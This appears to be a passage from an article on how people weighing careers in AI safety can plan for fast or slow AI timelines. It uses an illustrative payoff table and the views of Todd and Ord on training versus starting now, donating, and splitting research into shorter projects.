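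Todd thinks it is a mistake for most people to plan only for the fastest scenario, as some do because it is the most dangerous and the world would be least prepared for it. A student might be able to do very little by 2029, but someone who has spent ten years rising through a government could have 10 or 100 times as much influence. He advises younger people to give more weight to the second scenario, and experienced people to concentrate on the fastest because they have less to gain from further training.

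To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose a student and an experienced official can each either start work now or train for several years. The invented values already account for help being worth more in the fast scenario, because fewer people are ready.

| | Value if AI arrives fast | Value if it arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Student starts now | 3 | 2 |
| Student trains first | 0 | 10 |
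| Official starts now | 30 | 10 |
| Official trains first | 0 | 12 |

The student and the official could agree on the forecasts and still be right to make opposite choices. The student should train unless the chance of fast arrival is above 73%, while the official should start now if that chance is even 7%.

Ord makes a similar calculation for slow projects. He once thought AI was too close for him to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he sees only a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. To be worth writing, it would have to do at least 1.25 times as much good as his best quick project before this discount, or more than twice as much for someone who agrees with Kokotajlo.

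Ord adds that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of quick work. Even so, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines. A new organisation or research field can grow enough to make up for the risk of being late. Writing a book or completing a PhD can sometimes make up for that risk too.

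### Choices that work on either timeline

For people who earn to give, the safest plan is to donate as they earn. They will already have helped if they lose their salary in four years, and they can continue giving if they keep it for 25. Saving for two decades and then giving works only if progress is slow. Some savings are useful whether progress is fast or slow, though, because they let a donor take a lower-paid safety job or get through a period without work.

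Experienced engineers can stay in their current jobs while they look for a safety job they could start within months. Todd has seen people change careers that quickly by taking a short course, talking to people at the organisations they want to join, and finishing a small project to show employers. If nobody hires them, he suggests spending a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere. Work that teaches them to design experiments and find errors is the better choice, because those skills should stay useful longer than routine programming if AI progress is fast, and lead to senior jobs if it is slow.

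Beginners have a harder choice, because a degree may take most of the remaining time. They could look for training that produces useful work early, such as a PhD whose first project tests current models and doesn't depend on work done in the final years. Someone who would enjoy the degree and could use it outside AI safety loses less if the forecast is wrong.

Conceptual researchers can do something similar by splitting a long question into parts. A researcher who wants to know how countries could share power over superintelligence might first spend three months on what two governments could verify about each other's data centres. Officials could use that answer in 2027, and the researcher would still need it in 2035 to answer the larger question.
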